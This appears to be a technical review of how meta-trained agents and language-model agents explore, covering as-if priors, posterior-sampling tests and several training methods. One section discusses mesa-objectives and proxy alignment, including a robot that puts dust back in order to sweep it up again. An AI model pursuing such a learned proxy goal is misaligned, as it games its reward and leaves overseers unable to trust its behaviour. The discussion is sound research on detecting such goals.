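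With reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B mostly stopped persisting with a broken tool, but it often gave up too early on one that recovered. When the tool was broken, the model answered from memory on 97% of questions with reasoning and 11% without. When the tool recovered after two failures, the reasoning model answered 47% of questions before seeing any real result. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent that, without help, based its decisions about when to stop partly on the evidence, and it still often searched until its budget ran out.

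Zhang and colleagues then added a rule outside the model. Once the model had judged five results in a row useless, the software allowed it only to answer. Success with a broken tool rose for every model, including from 40% to 51% for Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers had chosen this limit using tools that recovered after at most three failures. When a tool took longer to recover, the rule sometimes made the model give up just before the tool started working again.

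## What the failures show about the learner's assumptions

An agent that never tries arm B acts as if jackpots were rare or the game were short. To put this more exactly, suppose that no policy earns more than the agent's own policy π over tasks drawn from some distribution p and played for some horizon H:

π maximizes E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H ], with tasks drawn from p.

Then p is an as-if prior, meaning the beliefs about tasks under which the agent's behaviour would be optimal, whether or not the agent represents them. On this reading, an exploration strategy that persists in the wrong environment is a good policy for some other p and H. The agent that kept searching to the left, for example, acted as if the goal were certain to be there.

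An as-if prior, meaning one under which the agent's choices would be optimal, explains nothing if we can pick any prior we like. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors can make almost any policy optimal, including "always pull arm A". An as-if prior is informative only if we infer it from some of the agent's choices and it then predicts others.

### Networks that match the optimal agent

The main experimental support comes from Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. They trained recurrent networks on 14 tasks simple enough that the optimal behaviour could be calculated. In ten tasks the network predicted the next item in a random sequence, such as a series of coin flips. The other four were two-armed bandits. Every task lasted 20 steps.

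The coin tasks show how a prior affects behaviour. In one task, a coin's probability of heads was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so the best estimate of that probability after h heads in n flips is (h + 1)/(n + 2). In another, most coins favoured tails, and the best estimate is (h + 1)/(n + 6). After heads, tails, heads, the first formula gives 60% and the second 33%. The trained networks' predictions were almost indistinguishable from the optimal ones, so networks trained on the two sets of coins should respond very differently to the same three flips, and each would be wrong about the other's coins.

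Mikulik and colleagues compared total reward on the bandit tasks, because several policies can be equally good. The networks again matched the optimal agent closely. This is weaker evidence about exploration, since two agents can explore differently and earn the same reward. Another limitation is that the benchmark was the Gittins index, which is exactly optimal only when the game never ends.

The networks still performed well when the tests ran for 30 steps instead of 20. But the extension was modest and the tasks came from the same distribution, so the result doesn't show how the networks would explore over a much longer horizon.

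Mikulik and colleagues also compared what the agents remembered. An optimal agent playing a two-armed bandit with rewards of 1 or 0 needs only four numbers, the successes and failures of each arm. The bandit networks had a memory of 512 numbers. The comparison worked like this:

1. Give both agents the same history.
2. Train a separate small network to translate the memory of one agent into that of the other.
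3. Measure how close the translated memory is to the real one.
4. Let the second agent act from the translated memory, and check whether it does what the first agent would have done.

Translating the trained network's states into the optimal agent's worked well, but in the other direction the behaviour didn't always match. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks' states contain unnecessary distinctions. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the optimal agent the same counts but may leave a network in two different states, so there would be no single state to translate those counts into.

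The third step is weak evidence by itself, because even untrained bandit networks did well on it. An untrained network tends to reach a different state after every history, and a powerful enough translator can recover the counts from that state.

*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on more tasks, including bandits whose payouts change. Conventional recurrent networks often earned close to the best possible reward, even though their internal states differed markedly from the optimal agent's. A network can therefore behave as if it had certain beliefs without storing them in any compact form.

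The as-if reading also depends on training having worked. In Kuo and colleagues' version of the eleven-armed bandit, the conventional network learned to pull the clue arm first but didn't use the clue consistently. It is hard to think of a sensible prior under which an agent should give up reward for a clue and then use it only inconsistently.

Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, interpret failures similarly. Other researchers had found that an RL² agent trained to move a simulated ant robot forwards couldn't move it backwards. Alver and Precup consider this unsurprising, because an agent that has never trained on moving backwards can't form a correct belief that this is now its task. Their own experiments don't test that explanation directly. They erased one agent's memory between episodes but told it the task after the first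 episode, and it behaved like an ordinary agent. But each environment contained only two tasks, the same ones in training and testing, so the ordinary agent could have matched it by remembering where the last reward was.

### Two tests of Bayesian sampling

Matching an optimal agent's reward is easier than matching its probabilities. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen and colleagues tested decision-pretrained transformers (DPT), which are trained with Lee and colleagues' method to predict the best arm from past pulls. In theory, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, this training produces a posterior sampler, an agent that samples one possible task from its current beliefs and applies a fixed rule to it. Thompson sampling, for example, pulls the sampled task's best arm.

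A posterior sampler must satisfy two conditions. First, the order of the evidence shouldn't matter if the payout rates are fixed, so an arm that has paid out on 6 of 10 pulls is equally promising whether the successes came early or late.

The second is that an agent's expected future belief should equal its present one, which mathematicians call the martingale property. Suppose an agent playing an easy linked bandit, with payout probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, is 90% sure that the left arm is the good one. If it pulls that arm, it expects a reward with probability 0.82, which would raise its belief to 98.8%. With probability 0.18 it gets nothing, and its belief falls to 50%. The average is

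0.82 × 98.8% + 0.18 × 50% = 90%.

If the average came to 95%, the agent should already have been 95% sure.

Chen and colleagues used bandits with five arms, and others with ten arms whose payouts depended on two shared unknown numbers. To test the first condition, they took records of play from 5,000 bandits and changed each one without altering any arm's number of pulls or total reward. One change sorted the pulls from lowest reward to highest. Another replaced the individual rewards but kept each arm's average. The transformer's probabilities for the next pull should have stayed the same, but they shifted systematically in all 56 tests.

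The second test needs a model that can also predict rewards, so Chen and colleagues built two variants. DPT′ predicts the best arm and a reward from it. GDPT predicts the next pull and reward in records of Thompson sampling. Each model generated 5,000 possible continuations of a fixed record, and the researchers checked whether the average of its later probabilities matched its current ones. DPT′ failed every test, and GDPT failed 78 of 80.

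But in bandits with Gaussian rewards, GDPT's regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling. The researchers built versions of DPT and DPT′ whose outputs couldn't depend on the order of the record. These passed the sorting test automatically but still failed the others, so sensitivity to order wasn't the main problem.

### What failing the tests rules out

The failures are strong evidence that these transformers aren't exact posterior samplers for bandits with fixed payouts, but they don't show that the transformers differ greatly from such samplers. With 5,000 records, a test can detect a very small average difference, and a tiny p-value means only that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The results are therefore easier to reconcile with those of Mikulik and colleagues, who asked whether networks came close to the optimal agent, whereas Chen and colleagues looked for any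 systematic difference. Mikulik and colleagues' networks may well have had the same sensitivity to order, since the networks' memories seemed to distinguish between reordered histories.

A learner can also fail the first test and still be Bayesian. If it expects payouts to drift, it should give more weight to recent rewards. That expectation would be wrong in these bandits, but a Bayesian learner can have wrong beliefs.

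The second test has a more serious limitation for studying exploration, because it uses action probabilities. A posterior sampler chooses actions based only on the task it has drawn, whereas a Bayes-optimal explorer also considers what it could learn and how much time is left. In the jackpot problem with q = 0.1 and H = 100, the optimal agent tries B first with probability 1. On the next pull it chooses B only if B was a jackpot, which happens 10% of the time. Its expected probability of pulling B drops from 1 to 0.1, so it fails the test even though its beliefs are perfect. Thompson sampling passes because it pulls B with probability 0.1 from the start.

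DPT′ may have failed partly because of how it learned to predict rewards. The records it read included rewards from every kind of arm, but it was trained to predict rewards only from the best arm, so it may predict rewards that are too high for the other arms. If the model adds these predicted rewards to the record, those arms will look better than they are. GDPT's failures are more convincing because it learned to predict the reward of whichever arm came next in the record.

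### One behaviour, several assumptions

Even if an as-if prior describes an agent well, a single failure can't tell us what that prior is. In the jackpot problem where arm A pays 0.5, trying B is worthwhile only if q is above 1/(H + 1). An agent that never tries B could be assuming that

- 5% of B arms are jackpots and the game lasts 10 pulls (the threshold is 9.1%), or
- 0.5% of B arms are jackpots and the game lasts 100 pulls (the threshold is 0.99%).

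A third possibility is that the agent has learned to pull A whatever happens and has no belief about B. Lange and Sprekeler's networks that never explored may have been like this, since their memory settled into the same pattern whichever arm was better.

All three agents make the same moves, so more games of the same kind won't help us distinguish them. We have to change something that affects them differently. Suppose they have an input that states the horizon, and we vary it:

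| Agent | 10 pulls | 100 pulls | 1,000 pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes 5% of B arms are jackpots | stays with A | tries B | tries B |
| Assumes 0.5% of B arms are jackpots | stays with A | stays with A | tries B |
| Always pulls A | stays with A | stays with A | stays with A |

The stated horizon at which an agent starts trying B also suggests how common it assumes jackpots are. An agent that switches when the horizon passes 19 pulls acts as if 1 in 20 B arms were jackpots, and one that switches at 199 acts as if 1 in 200 were.

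Lowering A's payout, which the agent knows, would be a much less useful change. The agent that assumes 5% and 10 pulls would start trying B once A paid less than 0.345, and the one that assumes 0.5% and 100 pulls would do so below 0.334. This test could expose the fixed habit, but it would hardly distinguish the two beliefs.

The experimenter should also change only one feature at a time. If the horizon and the frequency of jackpots both increase and the agent still ignores B, its assumption about either one could be responsible. A network may have learned a separate response to each training horizon, so the most informative horizons to test are ones absent from training.

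### Scripted histories

An agent's own choices determine what evidence it gets, so two agents are hard to compare after their first few choices. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) describes the Horizon Task, which psychologists use to avoid this problem. A player chooses between two slot machines, but the experimenter dictates the first few choices. The player then gets either one free choice or six. Information gained from the first free choice may improve the next five if the player has six, but has no later use if the player has only one. Players in both versions make their first free choice after seeing the same kind of evidence, and only the value of new information differs.

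*CogBench* (2024) uses this task to test language models. Four dictated choices show the player either each machine twice, or one machine three times and the other once. In the second case, choosing the less familiar machine counts as directed exploration, meaning exploration guided by uncertainty. When the player has seen both machines equally often, choosing the one with the lower average counts as random exploration.

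An agent may also choose the less familiar machine because its one reward happened to be high. This is just as likely when only one choice is left, so the difference between the two horizons is a better measure than either rate alone. An agent that chooses the less familiar machine more often with six choices left than with one is responding to the value of information. If the rates are equal, its exploration doesn't depend on how useful the information is.

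Researchers can run the same test on trained recurrent networks. In *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the network received an input indicating which of the two horizons applied. During the dictated choices, the experimenters fed it the actions and rewards without changing its weights.

Experimenters can also use scripted histories to test whether an agent that never tries B could use a jackpot. They feed in a record in which the agent pulled B once and got a reward of 1, then let the agent continue. If it keeps pulling B, it can use the discovery, and its failure to try B must have another cause. If it goes back to A, it may never have learned to use a jackpot. However, an agent that never pulled B in training had no training on such records, so its response could be accidental.

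### Comparing beliefs with actions

A language model can list the answers it still considers possible, and an experimenter can compare that list with what the model does next. Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* with models that read both text and images. In one task, an object is under one of four cups and the agent has lifted two without finding it. The agent should lift another cup, since a guess would be right only half the time. The simulator calculates exactly which answers the evidence still allows, so the researchers could check both the stated belief and the decision.

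On some turns, the evidence was insufficient and the model itself listed several possible answers. Before training, the models answered anyway on 3–68% of these turns, depending on the model and the set of tasks, although the prompt told them to wait until the evidence identified the answer. A mistaken belief that the search was over can't easily explain this, because the models had just written that several answers were possible.

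After training that rewarded good decisions about when to answer, the figure fell to 0.1–2.2%. The models' stated beliefs didn't become consistently more accurate, and each step added about as much evidence as before. The main change was that the models acted on the beliefs they had stated. This is good evidence that premature stopping can come from how an agent uses its beliefs, although a model's stated belief may differ from what drives its choice.

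### Looking inside the network

Small recurrent agents don't output their beliefs, so researchers look for them in the network's memory. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) measures how much information the memory contains about the correct belief throughout training. Such measurements need care because the memory can contain information about the evidence that the agent doesn't use, as the untrained networks of Mikulik and colleagues show.

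Changing the agent's memory and observing its next action is a stronger test. Mikulik and colleagues did this by having an agent act from a translated memory. If an agent ignores B, an experimenter could look for a part of its memory that seems to encode the chance of a jackpot and raise the encoded value. If the agent then tries B, a belief probably controls its choice. If it still ignores B, either the agent acts from habit or the experimenter changed the wrong part.

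A learner may be working correctly even if no complete belief is found in it. *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* (2019) points out that the full belief is always enough for choosing the best action, but many tasks don't require it. For example, the ideal learner for linked bandits kept only each arm's lead, which was enough for its training tasks but not for independent arms.

### Does persistence reveal a different goal?

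An agent that keeps exploring after exploration has stopped increasing its reward may appear to have an objective other than reward. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two meanings of an agent's objective. The behavioural objective is what its actions appear to maximize. The mesa-objective is what a mesa-optimizer uses to score options in its internal search. Only a system that searches this way has a mesa-objective, but even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective in the trivial sense of behaving like a bottle cap, much as almost every policy has an as-if prior.

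Persistence alone doesn't show that an agent has a mesa-objective that differs from its reward. An agent may probe too much because it

- aims for reward but overestimates how often a probe pays off,
- has learned a fixed habit and doesn't search internally for anything, or
- has come to value information for its own sake.

Only the last of these would be a different goal. Hubinger and colleagues use the term proxy alignment for cases where a learned goal differs from the intended one but leads to good results in training. In one of their examples, a robot that values sweeping dusty floors cleans well until it finds a way to put the dust back and sweep it up again. Similarly, an agent that valued information would do well in tasks where information leads to reward and would over-explore elsewhere.

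Training may not distinguish between goals that produce the same behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an environment where pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later. An agent that values light and one that values pressing the button both press it as often as they can. Training selects agents by what they do, and this selection doesn't favour either one.

An experimenter can separate the explanations by making information useless, or by offering it in a new way:

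| Cause of the extra probing | On a pull it knows is the last | If a new, cheaper action gives the same information |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimates the payoff from probes | stops probing | uses the new action |
| Values information for its own sake | may still probe | uses the new action |
| Fixed habit | may still probe | repeats the old probe |

These are predictions about idealized agents. A real network may have learned to stop probing near the end of every game, as Lange and Sprekeler's grid-world agents did, and that could be part of a habit. It may also ignore a new action because it hasn't learned what the action does.

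Even if the agent optimizes, its choices may not be enough to identify what it values, because a different belief can often explain the same behaviour. An agent that never tries B when q = 0.1 and H = 100 gives up 4.55 points on average. It may believe that jackpots are much rarer than they are, or it may know the true frequency but dislike getting nothing so much that a single zero counts as a loss of more than about 5.1 points. To tell which, an experimenter would have to measure the agent's beliefs separately, for example by asking it to predict B's rewards.

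The agents that kept querying a broken search tool called its results useless almost every time, so they probably weren't overestimating the results they had already received. An agent that valued information would also have had little reason to keep collecting irrelevant text. Habit is the simplest explanation, but the agents may also have expected the tool to start working again. The researchers could check that by asking them before each query how likely the tool was to work.

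## Training methods that let exploration adjust

An agent that fails because its training tasks were too narrow can be trained on more kinds of task. It will then encounter fewer unfamiliar tasks, but it will have more possibilities to rule out in every task.

Suppose a goal is always in one of ten places, and the agent has to visit a place to find out whether the goal is there. If it never visits a place twice, it needs 5.5 visits on average. A designer who worries that the goal may move adds 90 places and trains a new agent on all 100 equally often. This agent needs 50.5 visits on average, even if the goal never leaves the original ten places.

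The designer can avoid most of this loss by keeping the original tasks common. If the goal is in one of the original ten places in 90% of training tasks, the best policy is to search those first. The agent then still needs an average of 5.5 visits when the goal is there, and 55.5 when it is elsewhere. This works so well only because a single visit rules a place out. In noisy tasks, training on extra possibilities lowers reward even when the task hasn't changed. For example, an agent trained on both linked and independent bandits can't infer the right arm's average reward from the left arm alone, so it sometimes has to pull an arm just to check. In an easy linked bandit, each needless check of the bad arm lowers expected reward by 0.8.

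Training on a wider range of tasks also helps less with tasks outside that range. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested simulated robots on new tasks. The robots did nearly as well as on familiar tasks when the new tasks fell between those used in training, but their scores dropped more when the new tasks lay outside the training range. The scores measure reward, so poor exploration may not be the cause of the larger drop.

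### How much change to prepare for

Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with an agent that must find a hidden target. When the target is inside the training region, the agent explores well and soon learns where to go. When the target is drawn from a slightly larger region, the agent's search fails, so it never gets the information it needs to adapt.

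They analyze a simple searcher that picks a place at random in each episode until it finds the goal, then returns there every time. If it picks place g with probability π(g), it needs 1/π(g) episodes on average to find a goal at g. The searcher that needs the fewest episodes on average makes π(g) proportional to √q(g), where q(g) is how often the goal is at g.

The table shows values calculated by applying this rule to the 100 places. Each row describes the best searcher for a designer who expects a given share of goals to fall outside the original ten places.

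| Share expected outside | Episodes if the goal is in the original ten | Episodes if it is elsewhere | Average if 10% are really outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | never finds it | no finite average |
| 1% | 13 | 388 | 51 |
| 10% | 20 | 180 | 36 |
| 50% | 40 | 120 | 48 |
| 90% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Preparing for either too little or too much change wastes episodes. On familiar tasks, this searcher wastes more episodes than the one in the earlier example because it doesn't remember where it has looked.

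### Choosing among prepared policies

A designer usually doesn't know how large the change will be. Ajay and colleagues' method, DiAMetR, therefore trains several policies for different amounts of change:

1. Train an RL² agent on the original tasks and keep a record of its play.
2. Use the record to train a model that generates new tasks, such as ones with targets in other places.
3. Set a limit ε on how far the mix of tasks may differ from the original mix. Train a new policy while a second learner shifts the mix, within that limit, towards tasks where the policy does badly.
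4. Repeat the third step with larger limits.
5. When new tasks arrive, treat each policy as an arm of a bandit and choose among them by Thompson sampling.

Each policy π in the third step aims to solve

min over π of max over q of E[ regret of π on tasks from q ], with D(p, q) ≤ ε,

where p is the original mix of tasks, q is the shifted mix, and D measures the difference between them. The experiments used nine policies, including the original one with ε = 0. A single "pull" meant running one policy on one new task, usually for two episodes. After 250 pulls, the chosen policy could handle further tasks from the same new mix within one such run.

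In the navigation experiments, training targets were up to 0.5 units from the start, and test targets were 0.5 to 0.7 units away. Other experiments changed the wind, the position of an object the agent had to find, or the place it had to push a block to. Ajay and colleagues compared DiAMetR with RL², VariBAD and HyperX, and gave those methods 250 runs of extra training on the new tasks. DiAMetR did better on the changed tasks. Its performance also fell as the changes got larger, but more slowly, so its lead grew.

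The extra training barely improved the other methods, which isn't surprising, since their original training took 37,500 runs. The comparison shows that choosing among prepared policies takes less experience than retraining, but retraining could still work.

In another version, training included targets at every distance, but distant ones were rare. Calculation puts fewer than 1% of targets between 0.65 and 0.7 units away. DiAMetR still had an advantage on distant targets, so including a task in training may not be enough if it rarely appears.

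On the original tasks, DiAMetR did at least as well as the other methods. The policy prepared for the largest change did worse when the actual change was small, as the calculation above suggests, but Thompson sampling could avoid that policy. The drawback is that DiAMetR has to train nine policies and use some runs to choose among them. With more policies, one is likely to fit better, but finding it takes longer. When rewards were dense, a single policy prepared for a medium change did about as well as choosing among the nine.

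### When none of the policies fits

If the real change is larger than any of the nine policies allows for, Thompson sampling can only find the least bad one. When rewards are sparse, it may not find even that, because all nine policies might earn nothing, and 250 zeros would provide no basis for choosing among them.

The kind of change matters as well as its size. For the sparse-reward tasks, Ajay and colleagues built their task generator on the assumption that reward depends on the distance to a single target. Policies did worse on changed tasks when the generator lacked this structure. A generator with this structure can move the target further away, but it can't produce a task in which a trusted clue becomes false, so training would not have prepared any of the policies for that.

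Even the shape of the new region can matter. Ajay and colleagues built a variant in which each policy specialized in a different ring around the training region. When the test targets lay in separate rings, it succeeded almost every time and did better than standard DiAMetR. When they lay anywhere in a larger disc that included the old region, it did no better than RL², and standard DiAMetR did best. To pick the better version, a designer would have to know which kind of change to expect.

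The method also needs the change to stay the same throughout the 250 runs. It offers little help with a single unfamiliar task.

### An agent that can't favour an arm by its label

An ordinary network has separate weights for each action, so it can learn in training that the first arm is usually the good one. Kirsch and colleagues designed an architecture, SymLA, that can't learn this. It replaces each connection between an input and an output with a small recurrent network:

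h(a, b) ← f( h(a, b), m(a), m(b), r ).

Here h(a, b) is the memory of the small network that connects input a to output b, m(a) and m(b) are messages from the two sides, and r is the latest reward. The full version also feeds back messages from the previous step. All the small networks use the same learned function f, but each has its own memory, which starts at random values. Swapping the labels of two arms doesn't change how the agent learns. A designer can also add arms by adding copies of the small network.

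Suppose an agent trained on the jackpot problem with 100 pulls per game, where only one B arm in 200 was a jackpot. An ordinary agent learns to pull A from the start. A symmetric agent can't tell which arm is A until it has pulled one, so it tries B first in half its games. By calculation, this loses about 0.12 per game on the training tasks. If half of all B arms later become jackpots, the symmetric agent averages about 62.4 per game, while the ordinary agent still earns 50.

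Kirsch and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in a small grid world where hearts gave a reward of 1 and traps gave −1. The ordinary recurrent agent collected hearts from the start, while SymLA began with almost no reward and had to learn which object was good. When they swapped the rewards, the ordinary agent kept collecting hearts and lost points, but SymLA learned to collect the traps. SymLA also coped when they shuffled the observations and actions in three standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, whereas the ordinary agent failed.

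On Wang and colleagues' five sets of two-armed bandits, SymLA performed about as well as the ordinary network. Kirsch and colleagues expected this, because neither arm was better on average in training. Symmetry also doesn't remove a false assumption that the arms are linked, because the rule "if one arm is good, the other is bad" stays the same when the arms swap labels.

The number of arms also affected the results. Agents trained on 8, 10 or 12 arms had a regret of 13 to 17 over 100 pulls on bandits of any of these sizes. On two-armed bandits, their regret was 12, 14 and 20 respectively, compared with 4.2 for agents trained on two arms and about 16.7 for picking arms at random. The agents trained on more arms may have kept searching as if there were more arms to check, but regret alone isn't enough to confirm this. Agents trained on two arms did very badly on the larger bandits.

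SymLA also needs more computation. If it uses as many small networks as an ordinary recurrent agent has weights, it is 256 (16²) times slower, though Kirsch and colleagues note that fewer networks may be enough.

### Giving the agent ordinary action values

A recurrent network or transformer has to learn its own way of summarizing experience, and that summary may work poorly on longer or unfamiliar tasks. Bhatia, Nashed and Zilberstein (2023), in *RL³*, add a summary that doesn't depend on the training distribution. While the agent plays, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm estimates the value of each action in the current task:

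Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ], with the maximum over the next action a′,

where s is the current state, r is the reward, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. The agent receives these values, together with the number of times it has tried each action in that state, in addition to its history. The values don't depend on the order of the evidence, and they cover the whole task however long it lasts.

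Bhatia and colleagues compared this agent with a transformer version of RL², which received the same inputs except the values and counts. The figures are average total rewards.

| Task | RL² | RL³ |
|---|---|---|
| Five-armed bandit, 500 pulls | 392.1 | 393.2 |
| The same with different payouts | 430.2 | 434.9 |
| Small random worlds, 500 steps | 927.8 | 926.9 |
| The same agents with 1,000 steps | 1,871.8 | 1,916.8 |
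| 13-by-13 grid | 584 | 902 |
| The same with more obstacles | 384 | 691 |
| The same with more dangerous tiles | 283 | 647 |
| The same with the goal always in a corner | 319 | 508 |

The values made almost no difference on the familiar bandits and random worlds, but they helped a little when the horizon doubled. They may have improved memory rather than exploration, because the transformers' input was limited to a moving window of recent steps, while the values also covered earlier ones.

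RL³ had a large lead on the grids, including 318 points on the familiar ones. Its lead was similar with more obstacles or more dangerous tiles, but shrank to 189 when the goal was always in a corner. In that case, both agents earned about 55% of their familiar score, though some of that drop is unavoidable because the agent starts in the centre, far from the corners. These results show that RL³ is the better agent on grids, but they are weaker evidence that it adjusts its search better.

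A version that calculated values for pairs of neighbouring tiles earned 645 in the corner test. It added about 10% to the computing time, while the full version doubled it on these grids.

Action values don't help with an option the agent never tries, because that option's estimated value never changes.

### Training on curiosity

Yang and Chen (2025), in *In-Context Curiosity*, address a weakness of decision-pretrained transformers. If the recorded play mostly shows an expert pulling the best arm, the transformer may learn to settle too early. Yang and Chen added a second network that predicts each arm's average reward, and changed the training loss to

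−log π(a*) − λ Σₐ π(a) × (predicted average of a − true average of a)².

The first term rewards putting probability on the best arm, a*. The second, weighted by λ, rewards putting probability on arms whose payouts the predictor gets wrong.

Suppose λ is 200, the policy gives the best arm a probability of 0.9, and the predictor already estimates that arm's average correctly. By calculation, moving a little probability to another arm lowers the loss if the prediction for that arm is off by more than about 0.075. Once the predictions are accurate enough, the bonus no longer encourages exploration.

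The tests used three-armed bandits with increasing reward variance. One training set contained varied play and variances from 0.1 to 1. The other consisted mostly of expert play and had a variance of only 0.1. As the test variance rose, regret increased more slowly with the curiosity term than without it, especially after training on the expert data. The expert-data result is more relevant because the varied training set already included test variances such as 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. With λ = 0, the agent behaved much like the original transformer, so the gain seems to come from the curiosity term rather than the extra network.

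At higher variances, the advantage gradually disappeared. Setting λ too high also made the agent neglect good arms and could destabilize training. The method needs the arms' true averages during training, although estimates from the records worked about as well in preliminary tests. Training and running the agent both took about twice as much compute. The curiosity term applies only during training, so the agent still enters a new task with a fixed strategy, though one that explores more.

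### A memory that keeps training

Continued weight updates can help an agent out of an old search pattern, but updates based on reward stop when every reward is zero. Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *METTA*, update only the agent's memory, using a signal that doesn't need reward. Within each episode, the memory is a small model with weights M. At every step, the agent adjusts them by

M ← M − η ∇ ½ ‖ f_M(k) − v ‖²,

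where k and v are two learned encodings of the latest experience, f_M(k) is the memory's prediction of v, and η is the size of the update. The memory restarts in each episode, but the agent keeps a summary of every earlier one. The rest of the network stays fixed, so outer training still determines how the memory affects the search.

The agent succeeded in more than half of its attempts at robot-arm tasks from families it hadn't trained on. However, it could see the goal's position in those tasks, and switching off its memory updates made little difference in the version with ten training families. In mazes with sparse rewards, the agent succeeded far less often without these updates. In a pushing task with a hidden goal, the agent without them did much worse in its first episode and still hadn't caught up with the full agent after 25 episodes.

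Another option is to leave exploration out of training. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) uses a transformer with fixed weights to improve a policy from recent experience, and leaves exploration to a handwritten rule that selects a random action 10% of the time. After training on random tasks, the transformer could also improve a policy for crossing a three-by-three grid beside a cliff. The rule doesn't depend on where reward was during training, but random steps that are enough to explore nine squares would rarely reach a distant goal.

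| Method | What may change | What the designer must know | Do weights change in the new task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider training | Anything within the new range | The range and how common each task should be | No |
| DiAMetR | The size of the change | The kind of change and its largest likely size | No |
| SymLA | The labels and number of actions and observations | That labels carry no information worth keeping | No |
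| RL³ | The horizon and layout, to some extent | A way to calculate action values in the new task | No |
| In-Context Curiosity | The noise in rewards, up to a point | The arms' averages in training, or estimates of them | No |
| METTA | The maze or family of robot tasks | Training tasks that teach useful memory updates | Only in the memory |

### Measuring the search itself

Most of these experiments report reward or success, which can rise for reasons other than better exploration. Several studies from 2026 also measure what agents try. Najar and colleagues recorded how much of a maze each agent visited and how much consecutive episodes overlapped, with 1 meaning that the agent covered exactly the same ground again. ECET and TrMRL are earlier transformer-based agents.

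| Agent | Share of maze visited | Overlap between episodes | Steps to the goal or time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METTA | 0.447 | 0.792 | 195 |
| ECET | 0.250 | 0.935 | 427 |
| TrMRL | 0.330 | 1.000 | 373 |

TrMRL's overlap of 1 is an average over all episodes, so it could reflect either fixed probing that keeps failing or useful repetition of a route after the agent has found the goal.

Lin and colleagues avoid this by counting new squares only after failures. In mazes, after failing twice, their model reached 1.48 new squares on its third attempt, compared with 1.27 for the model with ordinary training and 0.94 for the untrained model. The differences are small, and each model failed in different mazes. A better model probably fails mainly in harder mazes, so these figures may understate its advantage.

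*Look Before You Leap* (2026) separates finding information from using it. One language model explores for a fixed number of steps and passes what it has learned to a second model, which attempts the task. The second model is always the same, so differences in its success reflect what the explorer found. It did better with information from explorers given exploration-aware training than from explorers trained only to complete tasks. When acting alone, the model trained only on tasks repeated actions at a rate of 63.4%, compared with 24.9% after exploration-aware training. Its performance also dropped more on altered versions of the household tasks in ALFWorld. Jiang and colleagues found that LaMer's training kept an agent's attempts more varied than ordinary reinforcement learning did, though varied attempts aren't necessarily informative.

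It also matters whether the agent is told about the change. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) points out that success after an announced change mostly shows that an agent can use the announcement. A hidden change also tests whether the agent can notice it and explore again.

In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026), a group of tools that a language-model agent has relied on becomes unreliable without warning, while the tools' descriptions stay the same. The test later splits each run into three branches. In the first, a group that the agent used earlier becomes reliable again; in the second, a group it has never used becomes reliable; and in the third, nothing changes. An agent that only falls back on old habits could do well in the first branch but not the second. The third branch shows how much the agent explores when there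 is nothing new to find.
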